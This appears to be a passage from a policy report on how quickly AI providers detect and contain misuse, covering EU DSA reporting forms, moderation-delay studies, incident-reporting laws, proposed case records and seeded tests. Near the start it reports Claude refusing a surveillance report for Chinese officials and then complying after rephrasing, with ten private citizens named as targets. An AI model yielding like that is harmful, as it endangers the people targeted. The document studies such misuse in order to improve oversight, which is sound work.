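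The reports also contain admissions that a purely promotional document would omit. Anthropic describes a consultant in Mali who used Claude to build a national surveillance system covering about 25 million SIM cards. The system ran on local computers with a local model, so banning the consultant stopped further work with Claude but left the system running. In another case, Claude refused to write a report for Chinese security officials, then complied when the user rephrased the request and named ten private citizens as targets for "control".

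The most useful parts of these reports for measuring speed are the lists of websites, account names and other traces that the companies publish alongside their cases. Outsiders can sometimes use these to find out when a domain was registered or when a post containing ChatGPT's exact words appeared. For example, one fake news outlet that Anthropic linked to an election-manipulation service in Malaysia registered its domain on 10 May 2026. The registration date doesn't show when the operators first used Claude, since they may have built the site before or after they opened their account.

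A post that matches a model's output is better evidence, because the misuse must have begun by the time the post appeared. If the same account was still producing new text six weeks later, the exposure time was at least six weeks. Outsiders could calculate such minimums for many campaigns, needing only the list of matching posts from the provider. The results would over-represent campaigns that publish their output, such as propaganda, and leave out nearly all hacking and most scams. These minimums would also make every provider look faster than it was, and only the provider could work out by how much.

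## What the law already makes providers time

AI providers voluntarily publish almost no response times, but the European Union's Digital Services Act (DSA) already requires them to publish a few. The EU adopted the Act in October 2022, a month before ChatGPT launched, and it now covers parts of both ChatGPT and Claude.

### The EU reporting form

*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2024/2835* (2024) contains a standard form that services have had to use for their reports since July 2025. Most services report once a year and the largest every six months, within two months of the end of each period. Providers give median times in hours.

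| What the provider times | Clock starts | Clock stops |
|---|---|---|
| A government order to act against illegal content | The order arrives | The provider carries it out |
| A notice of illegal content | The notice arrives | The provider acts on it |
| A user's complaint about a decision, such as a ban | The user sends it | The provider tells the user the outcome |
| An own-initiative action | No time required | No time required |

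The time for notices comes closest to the measures discussed so far, but it covers only a small part of a campaign. Suppose a bank reports a customised chatbot that writes scam messages, and the provider removes it six hours later. The provider would enter six hours even if the scammers had already used the chatbot for three months and kept 20 other accounts for weeks afterwards.

Providers may also leave out notices they decided not to act on, which makes some sense because a rejected notice has no action to time. A provider that took a median of five hours to act on 100 notices, and a month to reject 900 others, could therefore report a median of five hours. However, the form requires the number of notices and the number of actions, so a reader could at least see that most notices led to no action.

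The Act requires providers to report median times for orders, notices and complaints, but only the numbers and types of actions they take on their own initiative. For these actions, providers report how many they took, how many followed purely automated detection, and how many accounts they suspended or closed, but not how long any of it took. Most misuse campaigns come to light through a provider's own software or investigators, so the Act doesn't require providers to time their response to most campaigns.

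The form's definition of "own initiative" also covers every action that didn't follow a government order or a notice sent through the official reporting channel. If WhatsApp sent OpenAI its lead about the Cambodian scam network by some other route, any resulting bans that fell within the report would count as OpenAI's own initiative. OpenAI wouldn't have to state how long it took to respond to the tip, even though both companies would know when it arrived.

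The list of categories has entries for phishing, fake accounts and foreign information manipulation, but none for writing malware or breaking into networks. Providers can add their own subcategories. If one provider files hacking under "risk for public security" and another under "other violation", their category totals won't match even if they banned the same people.

Anthropic's voluntary figures include how many bans it reversed but not how quickly. The complaint times could fill that gap, since the form has a separate line for complaints about suspended or closed accounts. But the complaints part applies only to online platforms, which are services that spread their users' content to the public, so it may cover little of an AI service beyond features such as shared chatbots.

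### What OpenAI and Anthropic filed for 2025

OpenAI and Anthropic have both completed the form for 2025 and published a short explanation with the data. OpenAI's *2025 EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report Cover Letter* lists ChatGPT, its search function, the catalogue of customised chatbots called GPTs, a forum for developers, and the first version of the video generator Sora. Anthropic's *EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report* (2026) covers only the parts of Claude.ai that fall within the Act. Anthropic adds that the form isn't always suitable for a service like Claude.ai.

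Neither company lists its API or its coding tool. The espionage campaign of September 2025 falls within the period of Anthropic's report, but the attackers used Claude Code, so the report probably leaves it out. It would also leave out attackers who use stolen API keys, because the API isn't listed.

OpenAI's figures also cover only users located in the EU. A scam network in Cambodia would normally be outside the data even if all its victims were European, and so would most of the influence operations in OpenAI's threat reports. A very good median in the EU form would therefore be weak evidence of how OpenAI handles the campaigns it chooses to publicise.

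The reports cover different periods as well, since OpenAI's runs for the whole of 2025 and Anthropic's starts in May. Some of OpenAI's entries need explaining before anyone can compare them with another company's:

- A median of "0 hours" means between one and 30 minutes.
- If a category had only one notice, OpenAI gives no median for it.
- OpenAI sorts notices by what the sender alleged, even if it then acted for a different reason.
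- If OpenAI removes a piece of content and also closes the account, it counts two actions.
- OpenAI enters warnings to users as suspensions of the service.

The last of these could easily mislead someone looking for evidence of enforcement, because the form counts warnings as suspensions. If OpenAI warned 900 users and suspended 100, the form would show 1,000 suspensions, even though the 900 could still use ChatGPT.

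OpenAI received no orders from EU governments in 2025, so it had no response times to report for them. *OpenAI fails to respond to 19 out of 20 reports*, by the campaign group Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), describes a small outside test of how OpenAI handles notices, in this case EU users' reports of harmful answers. In September 2025, CCDH researchers posed as a 13-year-old girl in Dublin and held two conversations with ChatGPT, one about self-harm and suicide and one about eating disorders. OpenAI may have read the 19 reports it didn't answer, and some of the material may have been harmful without being illegal. But if it decided not to act on those reports, it could leave them all out of its median.

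### A median of medians

OpenAI's explanation also shows that it calculates the median time for each main category in the form, such as the protection of minors, in an unusual way. It works out the median time for each subcategory and reports the median of those medians, without giving more weight to subcategories with more notices.

Suppose a category has three subcategories:

| Subcategory | Notices | Time to act on each |
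|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 1 hour |
| B | 10 | 2 hours |
| C | 980 | 200 hours |

The three medians are 1, 2 and 200 hours, so OpenAI would report the middle one, 2 hours. If it took the median of all 1,000 notices instead, it would report 200 hours. Of the people who sent a notice, 98% waited more than eight days.

The method can also make a provider look slow. Suppose 980 notices in one subcategory took an hour each, ten in a second took 200 hours each, and ten in a third took 300. The reported figure would be 200 hours, although the pooled median is one hour. OpenAI disclosed the method, and there is no reason to think it chose the method to flatter itself. But someone who reports a scam wants to know how long a typical notice takes, and the reported figure describes the typical subcategory. The European Commission defines the field as the median time to act on a notice, which more naturally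 means the pooled figure.

Readers can partly correct for this, because the form gives the number of notices and the median for each subcategory. In the example, at least half of the 980 notices in subcategory C took 200 hours or more. Readers would know that at least 490 of the 1,000 notices took that long, and that the reported 2 hours was far from typical. This works only if OpenAI acted on nearly all of the notices, because the count includes rejected notices and the median may not.

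Anthropic's overview doesn't explain how the company combined its medians. If it pooled them, the two companies could have handled the same notices at the same speeds and still filed figures of 2 and 200 hours.

### What dated records show about social networks

The Act has also produced a much larger set of records that outsiders can use to calculate delays. Online platforms must submit a "statement of reasons" to the public DSA Transparency Database each time they restrict a user's content or account. Each statement gives the dates when the content appeared and when the platform acted. The time between them, the moderation delay, includes the period before anyone noticed the problem, so it is similar to a campaign's exposure time.

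*The DSA Transparency Database* (Trujillo, Fagni and Cresci, 2023) analysed 353 million statements that eight social networks submitted in the database's first 100 days. TikTok acted on 89% of items on the day they appeared. Facebook acted on 72% within a week but took more than 30 days to act on 21.5%. YouTube and Pinterest took more than 30 days to act on about 71%.

X reported that it had acted on every item the same day without any automation, which would have put it first in a ranking by moderation delay. The researchers considered the claim very implausible, especially since X described extensive automated moderation in its own transparency report.

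The start date is ambiguous even when platforms report it honestly, because the database uses one field for both the date of a post and the date a user opened an account. If Facebook closes a five-year-old account over something its owner wrote this morning, the record may show a delay of five years. More than half of Facebook's and Instagram's statements concerned accounts. The same field would be nearly useless for AI providers, whose main response to a campaign is to ban accounts, because it would show how old each account was rather than how long its user had been breaking the rules.

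*Automated Transparency* (Kaushal, Van de Kerkhof and colleagues, 2024) compared moderation delays for content posted before and after the database opened on 25 September 2023. The average delay was 457.9 days for the older content and 3.9 days for the newer. The paper suggests that platforms may have improved their processes or prepared for the new law.

Much of that difference probably comes from right truncation. A post published after the launch could enter the data only if the platform acted on it before the researchers stopped collecting, which excluded long delays. Most older posts that platforms removed quickly were gone before the database existed, so their short delays are missing. Suppose a platform always removes half of its bad posts after one day and the other half after 400 days. In the first 100 days of data, nearly all the delays for old posts would be 400 days and all the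 delays for new posts would be one day. The platform would seem to have become 400 times as fast, though its speed had not changed.

A full year of data reduces this problem. *Audit of takedown delays across social media reveals failure to reduce exposure* (Truong, Kim and colleagues, 2025) used statements from 2024 and kept only those where the platform had classified the content as illegal. It estimated each network's average delay by fitting a curve to the network's delays.

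| Network | Statements | Estimated average delay |
|---|---|---|
| TikTok | 90,409 | 6 days |
| Facebook | 8,613 | 31 days |
| Instagram | 3,005 | 87 days |
| Snapchat | 2,142 | 136 days |
| YouTube | 408,400 | 286 days |

These estimates are probably too low, because some items stayed up much longer than the curves predict. The ranking also depends heavily on the mix of cases. About 92% of YouTube's statements concerned copyright, where the average delay was 276 days. For hate speech, YouTube averaged 12 days and TikTok 10. But for content that endangered children, YouTube took 88 days and TikTok one, so the mix of cases explains only part of the gap.

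The most useful comparison for AI providers is between the platforms' official reports and how long illegal content stayed up. Most platforms reported a median of under 24 hours from notice to action in 2024, yet illegal content typically stayed up for weeks or months on four of the five networks. Truong and colleagues conclude that much of the delay comes before anyone detects or reports the content. The two sets of figures can't simply be subtracted from each other, because they cover different cases and one uses medians while the other uses averages. But those differences are unlikely to explain a gap between one day and 286 days.

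The length of the untimed period affects how much harm occurs. In a simulated social network, Truong and colleagues found that removing illegal posts after an average of one day reduced the number of times users saw them by only about 60%. When removal took longer than about 46 days, it made almost no difference. Misuse of a chatbot doesn't spread through a feed, so these figures don't apply to AI providers. The researchers want platforms to add a third date to each statement, the date of detection or notification, which would let outsiders tell slow detection from a slow response.

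#### Two official reports on the same actions

The standard form first applied to the largest social networks in the second half of 2025, which made it possible to check their reports against the database automatically. *Disarranged Harmonization of Transparency Reporting by Social Media Platforms* (Trujillo, Tessa and Cresci, 2026) made this check with 630 million statements. The reports and the database should give the same number of actions that followed a notice from the public.

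| Network | Actions in the database | Actions in the company's report |
|---|---|---|
| Facebook | 186,213 | 155,213 |
| YouTube | 210,933 | 418,761 |
| LinkedIn | 24,570 | 484 |
| Snapchat | 1,755,538 | 2,961 |
| X | None | 388,095 |

The researchers suspect that separate teams or systems at the same company produce the two sets of figures. That would be careless rather than deceptive, but it still makes the response times less reliable. Snapchat's median time to act could differ greatly depending on whether it covers about 3,000 actions or 1.8 million.

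Some of the oddities from 2023 remained. X again reported acting on almost everything the day it appeared. It also submitted almost nothing to the database for the first 56 days of the period, and its statements arrived a median of 31 days after the decisions they described. Pinterest's median moderation delay was 372 days.

The form also requires platforms to report the "recall" of their automated systems, which is the share of violating content that a system catches, but this figure doesn't reliably measure how much they miss. Pinterest reported 93%, Facebook 52%, and YouTube 0.15% for ordinary users' content but 99.96% for advertisements. YouTube probably used different methods for its two figures, since it is unlikely to miss nearly all violating content from users and almost none from advertisers. A platform can calculate recall only by comparing its system's results with violations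 it knows about from elsewhere, and its recall will look better if it knows about fewer of them. An AI provider that reported a recall of 95% therefore wouldn't have shown that it catches 95% of misuse campaigns.

### ChatGPT becomes a very large search engine

On 31 August 2026 the Commission designated ChatGPT as a "very large online search engine", a category for search services with at least 45 million average monthly users in the EU. *What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU* (Vermeulen and Lemoine, 2026) puts the figure for ChatGPT's search function at 159.1 million. OpenAI has four months to comply, according to the Law Society of Ireland's *ChatGPT faces extra obligations under DSA*, and Vermeulen and Lemoine expect the new duties to apply from January 2027.

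The main change for response times is that OpenAI will have to report twice a year instead of once. As a very large search engine, it will have to publish figures for January to June 2027 by the end of August 2027. On the yearly cycle, its January figures wouldn't have been due until the end of February 2028. The designation also requires outside audits, access for researchers, and a breakdown of OpenAI's EU user numbers by country.

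However, OpenAI will use the same form as before, so it still won't have to time the actions it takes on its own initiative. The designation by itself also won't require OpenAI to submit statements about ChatGPT's bans to the Transparency Database, because that duty applies to online platforms, not search engines.

It is also unclear how much of ChatGPT the stricter duties cover. The Commission calls it a "hybrid service", since people can use the chatbot without searching the web. Vermeulen and Lemoine compare this to Snapchat, which the Commission designated for its social network but not its private messages. They see a case for treating the chat function as a "related system" whose risks OpenAI must assess, but the Commission hasn't settled the question. A scammer who asks ChatGPT to translate a romantic message usually doesn't need web search, so whether the new duties apply to much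 of the misuse in OpenAI's threat reports depends on the Commission's answer.

The Commission didn't designate Claude that day, so Anthropic still reports once a year. Anyone comparing the two companies in 2027 will have yearly figures for Anthropic and half-yearly figures for the other company.

### Deadlines for telling the authorities

Another group of rules covers developers of the most capable models and does set deadlines in days or hours. The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, is a voluntary way for developers to show they comply with the AI Act. California's SB 53 has been in force since January 2026, and New York's RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027.

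| Rule | What the developer must report | Deadline | Clock starts when the developer |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU code | Serious, irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days | Learns that its model was involved |
| EU code | Serious cybersecurity breach | 5 days | Learns that its model was involved |
| EU code | A death | 10 days | Learns that its model was involved |
| EU code | Serious harm to health, fundamental rights, property or the environment | 15 days | Learns that its model was involved |
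| SB 53 | Critical safety incident | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | Discovers the incident |
| RAISE Act | Safety incident | 72 hours | Determines that an incident occurred |

All of these deadlines are for reporting to an authority, not for stopping the misuse. Suppose hackers use a model to do lasting damage to a power grid, and the developer learns of its model's role on 1 June. If it informs the EU's AI Office the next day, it meets the two-day deadline, even if it doesn't find the hackers' last account until August. If it closes every account within an hour but sends its report on 5 June, it misses the deadline.

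The deadlines don't measure detection either, because the clock starts only once the developer knows something. A company that fails to notice a campaign for a year misses no deadline during that year. New York's wording may allow some delay even after that, since a developer could spend weeks investigating before it "determines" that an incident occurred, much like the hospitals that left patients in ambulances until they were ready to start the clock.

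Most misuse campaigns will not reach these thresholds. SB 53 mainly concerns catastrophic harm, such as an incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes over $1 billion in damage, along with stolen model weights and loss of control that lead to injury or death. A romance scam with hundreds of victims or a network of fake news sites would not normally qualify. The EU's categories are wider, and a campaign like the 2025 espionage operation might count as a serious cybersecurity breach, but they also require serious harm to have happened already. A developer that stops an attack before it does damage may have nothing to report.

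For the few cases that qualify, regulators could receive some of the dates missing from threat reports. The EU code asks developers for the start and end dates of an incident, or their best estimate, and for updates at least every four weeks while it is unresolved. California requires the date of the incident. But developers send these reports to the authorities, not the public, and California exempts them from its public records law.

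## What data outsiders would need, and how they could get it

Under the new incident-reporting laws, regulators may learn the dates of a few very serious incidents. To compare how fast providers deal with ordinary misuse, outsiders would need a few facts about every campaign, recorded the same way at each company. Providers probably have most of these facts in their case files already.

### The smallest useful record

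The table fills in such a row for the fraud ring from the earlier examples, with some details added.

| Field | Entry for the fraud ring | What it makes possible |
|---|---|---|
| Harm type | Fraud | Comparing scams with scams and break-ins with break-ins |
| Severity band, based on the actor's goal and skill | 2 out of 4 | The share of the most serious campaigns contained within a day |
| First abusive use | 1 March | Time to detect and exposure time |
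| Source of the lead, and its date | Automated flag, 3 March | Review delay, speed of response to tips, and the share of cases the provider found itself |
| Detection | 20 March | Time to detect and time to contain |
| First ban | 21 March | How much of the time to contain went on finding more accounts |
| Containment | 24 March | Time to contain and exposure time |
| Accounts | 12 | Separating lone users from networks, and spotting providers that split one campaign into several |
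| Volume served | 4,000 harmful answers | Harmful output before containment |
| Known returns | One, on 2 April | Return rate and time to return |

Providers would have to number each row and send it to an outside body on the day they opened the case, and fill in the rest later. Like Project Zero's early announcements, this would stop them from quietly dropping slow cases. Any correction should leave the original entry visible.

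Some entries will be incomplete, which is better than filling them with guesses. If the provider's records went back only 30 days from detection, it could enter the first abusive use as "on or before 18 February". Analysts would then know that detection took at least 30 days and could treat the case like one that is still open.

If providers would agree to report only three fields, the most useful would be the dates when they detected the campaign, contained it, and received any tip about it. These would show how long containment took, which is the most reliable interval, and how quickly providers responded to tips.

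Case records can't show the share of campaigns that a provider missed, which has to come from somewhere else, such as capture–recapture or tests.

### What the scorecards reward

Two well-known scorecards already grade AI companies, but neither collects these dates.

The *AI Safety Index* (July 2026), from the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on large-scale risks from technology, covers nine companies. Seven outside experts weighed evidence on 37 indicators and gave Anthropic a C+, OpenAI and Google DeepMind a C, and xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral an F. None of the indicators measures response time. The closest one covers incident reporting, and its evidence includes the threat reports that Anthropic and OpenAI publish. A company could therefore improve its grade by publishing more reports without banning anyone sooner.

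*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 companies on 100 yes-or-no questions about what they disclose, and the average score was about 41. Several questions concern misuse, including whether a company discloses misuse incidents and whether it publishes statistics on enforcing its rules. A total alone is apparently enough to earn the point for enforcement statistics, since Anthropic earned full marks on its usage policy and its enforcement statistics are mostly totals, such as the 1.45 million bans in its *System Trust and Reporting* (2026).

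A high transparency score also doesn't mean that a company catches misuse quickly. IBM scored 95, the highest in the index's history, yet it says it lacks key information about how its customers' users behave.

Stanford CRFM could fairly easily add response times to its transparency index, since 55 of the 100 indicators were new in 2025, but getting companies to supply the times would be harder. According to *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), 74% of the companies contacted agreed to submit a report in 2024, but only 30% did in 2025. Anthropic was among those that stopped, so the researchers compiled its report from public sources. They couldn't do that for response times, which are rarely public.

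### Audits and researcher access in Europe

The DSA requires the largest services to undergo an independent audit every year. ChatGPT has been designated as one of these services, so the rule will apply to OpenAI from January 2027. KPMG's *Analysis of the 2024/2025 Digital Services Act audit reports* (2026) compares reports on 21 platforms and two search engines, and gives some idea of what to expect from such an audit.

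Auditors could often tell whether a company acted on time. In 43% of the reports, they gave a negative opinion on how platforms told people what had happened to their notices, partly because confirmations were late or missing. They also found significant delays in reporting suspected threats to life to the police. Some platforms sorted these threats by hand. Auditors with access to internal records can evidently find delays when the law requires them to check.

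Companies did worse on published statistics. Only 43% of the reports gave a fully positive opinion on the basic duty to publish moderation figures. Some figures didn't match the company's internal data, and some companies hadn't documented how they calculated theirs. Other platforms lacked the technical means to track repeat offenders, so an auditor would have struggled to verify how often they returned.

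The auditors' overall opinions are a poor basis for ranking companies. Auditors gave no overall opinion on Facebook or Instagram because the Commission had so many investigations open. X got a negative overall opinion for the same reason, although auditors had found nothing worse than "positive with comments" on any single duty. Snapchat was one of only two services with no negative opinions, yet its own figures for a slightly later period differed widely from the public database.

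An auditor could check the dates in the case record against the provider's logs. If the auditor picks 60 closed cases at random and finds no errors, they can be 95% confident that fewer than about 5% of all closed cases contain one. But DSA auditors check compliance with the Act, which doesn't require OpenAI to time the actions it takes on its own initiative, so they may have few relevant dates to check.

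Researchers might be able to request the dates directly. Vermeulen and Lemoine explain that vetted researchers can ask a designated service for data to study systemic risks in the EU, or how well its provider reduces them. The non-profit AlgorithmWatch is already using this right to study whether Google's AI summaries draw readers away from news sites. A study of how long covert influence operations use ChatGPT before OpenAI stops them would probably qualify, because the risks include harm to elections and civic debate. A study of romance scams might be harder to justify.

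Unvetted researchers can request only what is publicly accessible on ChatGPT's interface, which doesn't include bans. There is also little evidence of how well the access works in practice. KPMG found no negative audit opinions on it, but auditors had done limited testing. Since the Commission hasn't designated Claude, researchers couldn't use this right to get matching records from Anthropic.

### Pooling records from several providers

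An independent body could collect case records from every provider and work out which cases involved the same people. Providers could send scrambled versions of email addresses, payment details and web domains, so that the body could see that two entries matched without seeing the original details.

One of the hardest problems in comparing providers is that their mix of easy and hard cases may differ. Matching would help because analysts could compare how two providers handled the same group. Suppose 30 groups started using providers A and B at about the same time, and A opened its case first for 20 of them. That favours A, but if the two were equally fast, chance would produce a split at least this uneven about one time in ten. If A was first for 40 of 60 groups, chance would produce a split at least that uneven about one time in 70.

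Even then, the groups may not use both models in the same way. Hackers who write malware with A's model and only translate emails with B's are easier for A to detect. Analysts would also have to exclude cases that one provider found through a tip from the other. They would miss groups that use a separate identity at each company, and a stolen key would carry the victim's details instead of the thief's.

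The nearest thing to such a pool is the information-sharing agreement of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry-supported non-profit. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI have signed it. The agreement covers vulnerabilities, threats and worrying capabilities, but only where they concern national security or public safety, such as biological weapons and advanced hacking. Most scams and many influence operations would probably fall outside it. The Forum announced in February 2026 that its members had shared such information but, according to the Future of Life Institute, didn't say which firms had shared what.

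The agreement exists so that members can warn other companies, which they can do without recording how long a case took. They could add the dates of detection and containment to what they already share. Outsiders could trust the results more if a regulator or university held the records, because the Forum depends on the companies it would be comparing.

### Seeded tests and how many it takes

In a seeded test, an independent team would get written permission from the provider's senior management, then imitate a scam or hacking campaign using invented victims and computers the team owned. The staff who investigate misuse wouldn't be told. The team would record when it made its first rule-breaking request and when any warning or ban arrived, and would stop after a fixed period. It would then have a start date that doesn't depend on the provider's records, and would know which of its own campaigns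 the provider missed.

Suppose a provider catches 15 of 20 such tests within a week, or 75%. With so few tests, the share it would catch in the long run could be quite different. The Wilson interval gives a plausible range:

(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

Here p is the observed share, n is the number of tests, and z is 1.96 for 95% confidence. With p = 0.75 and n = 20, the range is about 53% to 89%. Wilson's formula also gives a sensible range at the extremes. For a provider that caught all 20, it gives 84% to 100%, while the simpler textbook formula would give 100% with no uncertainty.

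If a rival caught 12 of its 20 tests, its range would be 39% to 78%. The two ranges overlap too much to show which provider was better. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between true detection rates of 75% and 60%, testers would need about 150 tests at each provider. Covering three types of harm at four providers would take 1,800 tests.

Small tests can still reveal a very weak provider. If a provider caught only 3 of 20 campaigns, the range for its detection rate would be 5% to 36%, which is strong evidence that it misses most campaigns of that kind.

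These calculations assume that the tests are independent. If the team runs five designs four times each, a provider that catches one run of a design may well catch the other three. With a correlation of 0.5 between runs of the same design, 20 tests provide about as much information as eight independent ones, and the range for a 75% result widens to 41–93%. Varying the designs also makes it harder for staff to recognise a test and respond more carefully than usual.

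Imitation campaigns can't fully match real ones. Testers can't defraud anyone, so no victim will complain and no bank will send a tip, which could make a provider that relies on outside reports look worse than it is. A test that lasts a few weeks also can't show how a provider handles a group that spreads its work over a year.

### Grok and misuse in public view

Outsiders can sometimes observe misuse without a provider's help. For example, xAI's chatbot Grok posts images publicly on the social network X. Its image feature launched on 29 December 2025, according to South West Londoner's *Concerns rise over online harm after data reveals scale of sexualised images*. Users soon began making sexualised images with it, including of real people.

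On 22 January 2026, the Center for Countering Digital Hate, which had tested ChatGPT's handling of reports, estimated that Grok had posted about 3 million sexualised images, of which about 23,000 appeared to depict children. Researchers took a random sample of 20,000 from more than 4.6 million images that Grok had posted and classified them with the help of AI, according to MLex's *X's Grok chatbot generated 3 million sexualized deepfakes in 11 days* (2026). The images dated from 29 December to 8 January, according to The Daily Aus' *Grok created 3 million sexualised images in eleven days*.

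With a sample that large, the sampling error on the 3 million is only about 30,000 either way. The figure for children rests on roughly 100 images, so its range is wider, about 19,000 to 28,000. Both margins matter less than what the researchers counted. Their definition of "sexualised" included people in underwear or swimwear. Engadget's *Grok generated an estimated 3 million sexualized images* points out that they didn't examine the prompts, so the total combines altered photos of real people with images of people who don't exist.

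The dates of the response are also public. On 9 January, xAI limited the editing of existing images to paying users, and five days later X restricted Grok's ability to undress real people. The first restriction came 11 days after the launch and the second came 16 days after it. The second is the better end point for measuring the response, because paying users could carry on after the first. Grok was producing about 270,000 sexualised images a day during the sampled period, so the five-day difference could matter a great deal.

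On 15 January, when every image in the researchers' sample was about a week old or more, 29% of the sexualised images of children in it were still on X.

Outsiders still can't tell when xAI's staff first noticed the problem, or how many accounts were responsible. The images came from many people using a popular feature, not one organised group, and xAI's main remedy was to change the feature. The method also depends on public output. If people had made the same images in a private chat with another company's model, researchers would have had nothing to sample, and that company would have looked better only because its misuse was hidden.

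### Objections to sharing the data

Case records need no names or prompts, so most would reveal little about anyone. A rare case, such as the only virology case in a small country, could still be recognisable. The body that holds the records could keep them confidential and publish totals only for groups of at least ten cases. Matching people across providers is more intrusive, because a false match could link an innocent customer to a criminal. That risk is much smaller if the body publishes statistics and never passes matches back to providers.

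Some providers delete prompts quickly or never store them, often because business customers insist on it. They could still record the date and category of each flag without keeping the text. That would be enough to measure how quickly they respond to flags, but not to find earlier abuse that no classifier flagged. Providers should also publish the share of cases whose start they couldn't date. Otherwise, those that delete the most would appear to detect misuse fastest.

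Developers also sell access to their models through other companies' cloud platforms, where they may not be able to see the users. The fairest rule is that whichever company can see the user and cut them off files the row. This leaves gaps, but Wan and colleagues set a workable precedent by generally giving a company credit if it discloses what information it lacks and which party it depends on for it. A developer could likewise list the platforms it can't monitor, so that readers don't mistake missing cases for an absence of misuse.

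Attackers might use the figures to plan their campaigns. Publishing durations in bands, such as under a day, up to a week, up to 30 days, up to 90 days and longer, would hide exactly when a provider noticed a particular group. Analysts would lose little, because they could still calculate the share of campaigns contained within each limit. Delaying publication by a year would also help, and would give providers time to add campaigns they discovered late.

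If one provider were much slower than the others, neither precaution would hide that, and scammers might move there. But scammers can already learn a lot by opening accounts and seeing how long the accounts last, whereas customers and regulators can't. Wan and colleagues also found that eight of the 13 companies describe how they protect their models from theft. The eight include Anthropic and Google, which cite security as a reason for withholding other information, so general facts about security evidently don't always have to be secret.

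Providers have a stronger reason to worry about lawsuits. A victim's lawyer could use a row showing that a flag went unread for 17 days, and Wan and colleagues suggest that fear of liability may be one reason companies disclose less about risks than about capabilities. A law could stop plaintiffs from using the filed record as evidence while leaving the underlying logs available to the courts. Companies would then have less to lose by reporting honestly, though a bad figure would still embarrass them, and victims could still seek the same evidence they can today.

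Testers face legal risks because imitating a scammer breaks a provider's rules and may break the law. Many companies' disclosure policies include a safe harbour, a promise not to take legal action against researchers who act in good faith. Piao and colleagues treat it as a separate element of a policy because researchers need special protection. These promises generally apply to people looking for flaws that the policy covers, so they may not protect a tester who runs a fake fraud ring.

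A written agreement for each series of tests would be safer, but it would bind only the provider that signs it. A cloud platform or payment company that noticed the fake scam could still report the testers to the police. Providers could also refuse to sign, and the slowest ones have the most reason to refuse. A regulator with the power to order tests could solve both problems by giving the testers legal authority and requiring providers to take part.
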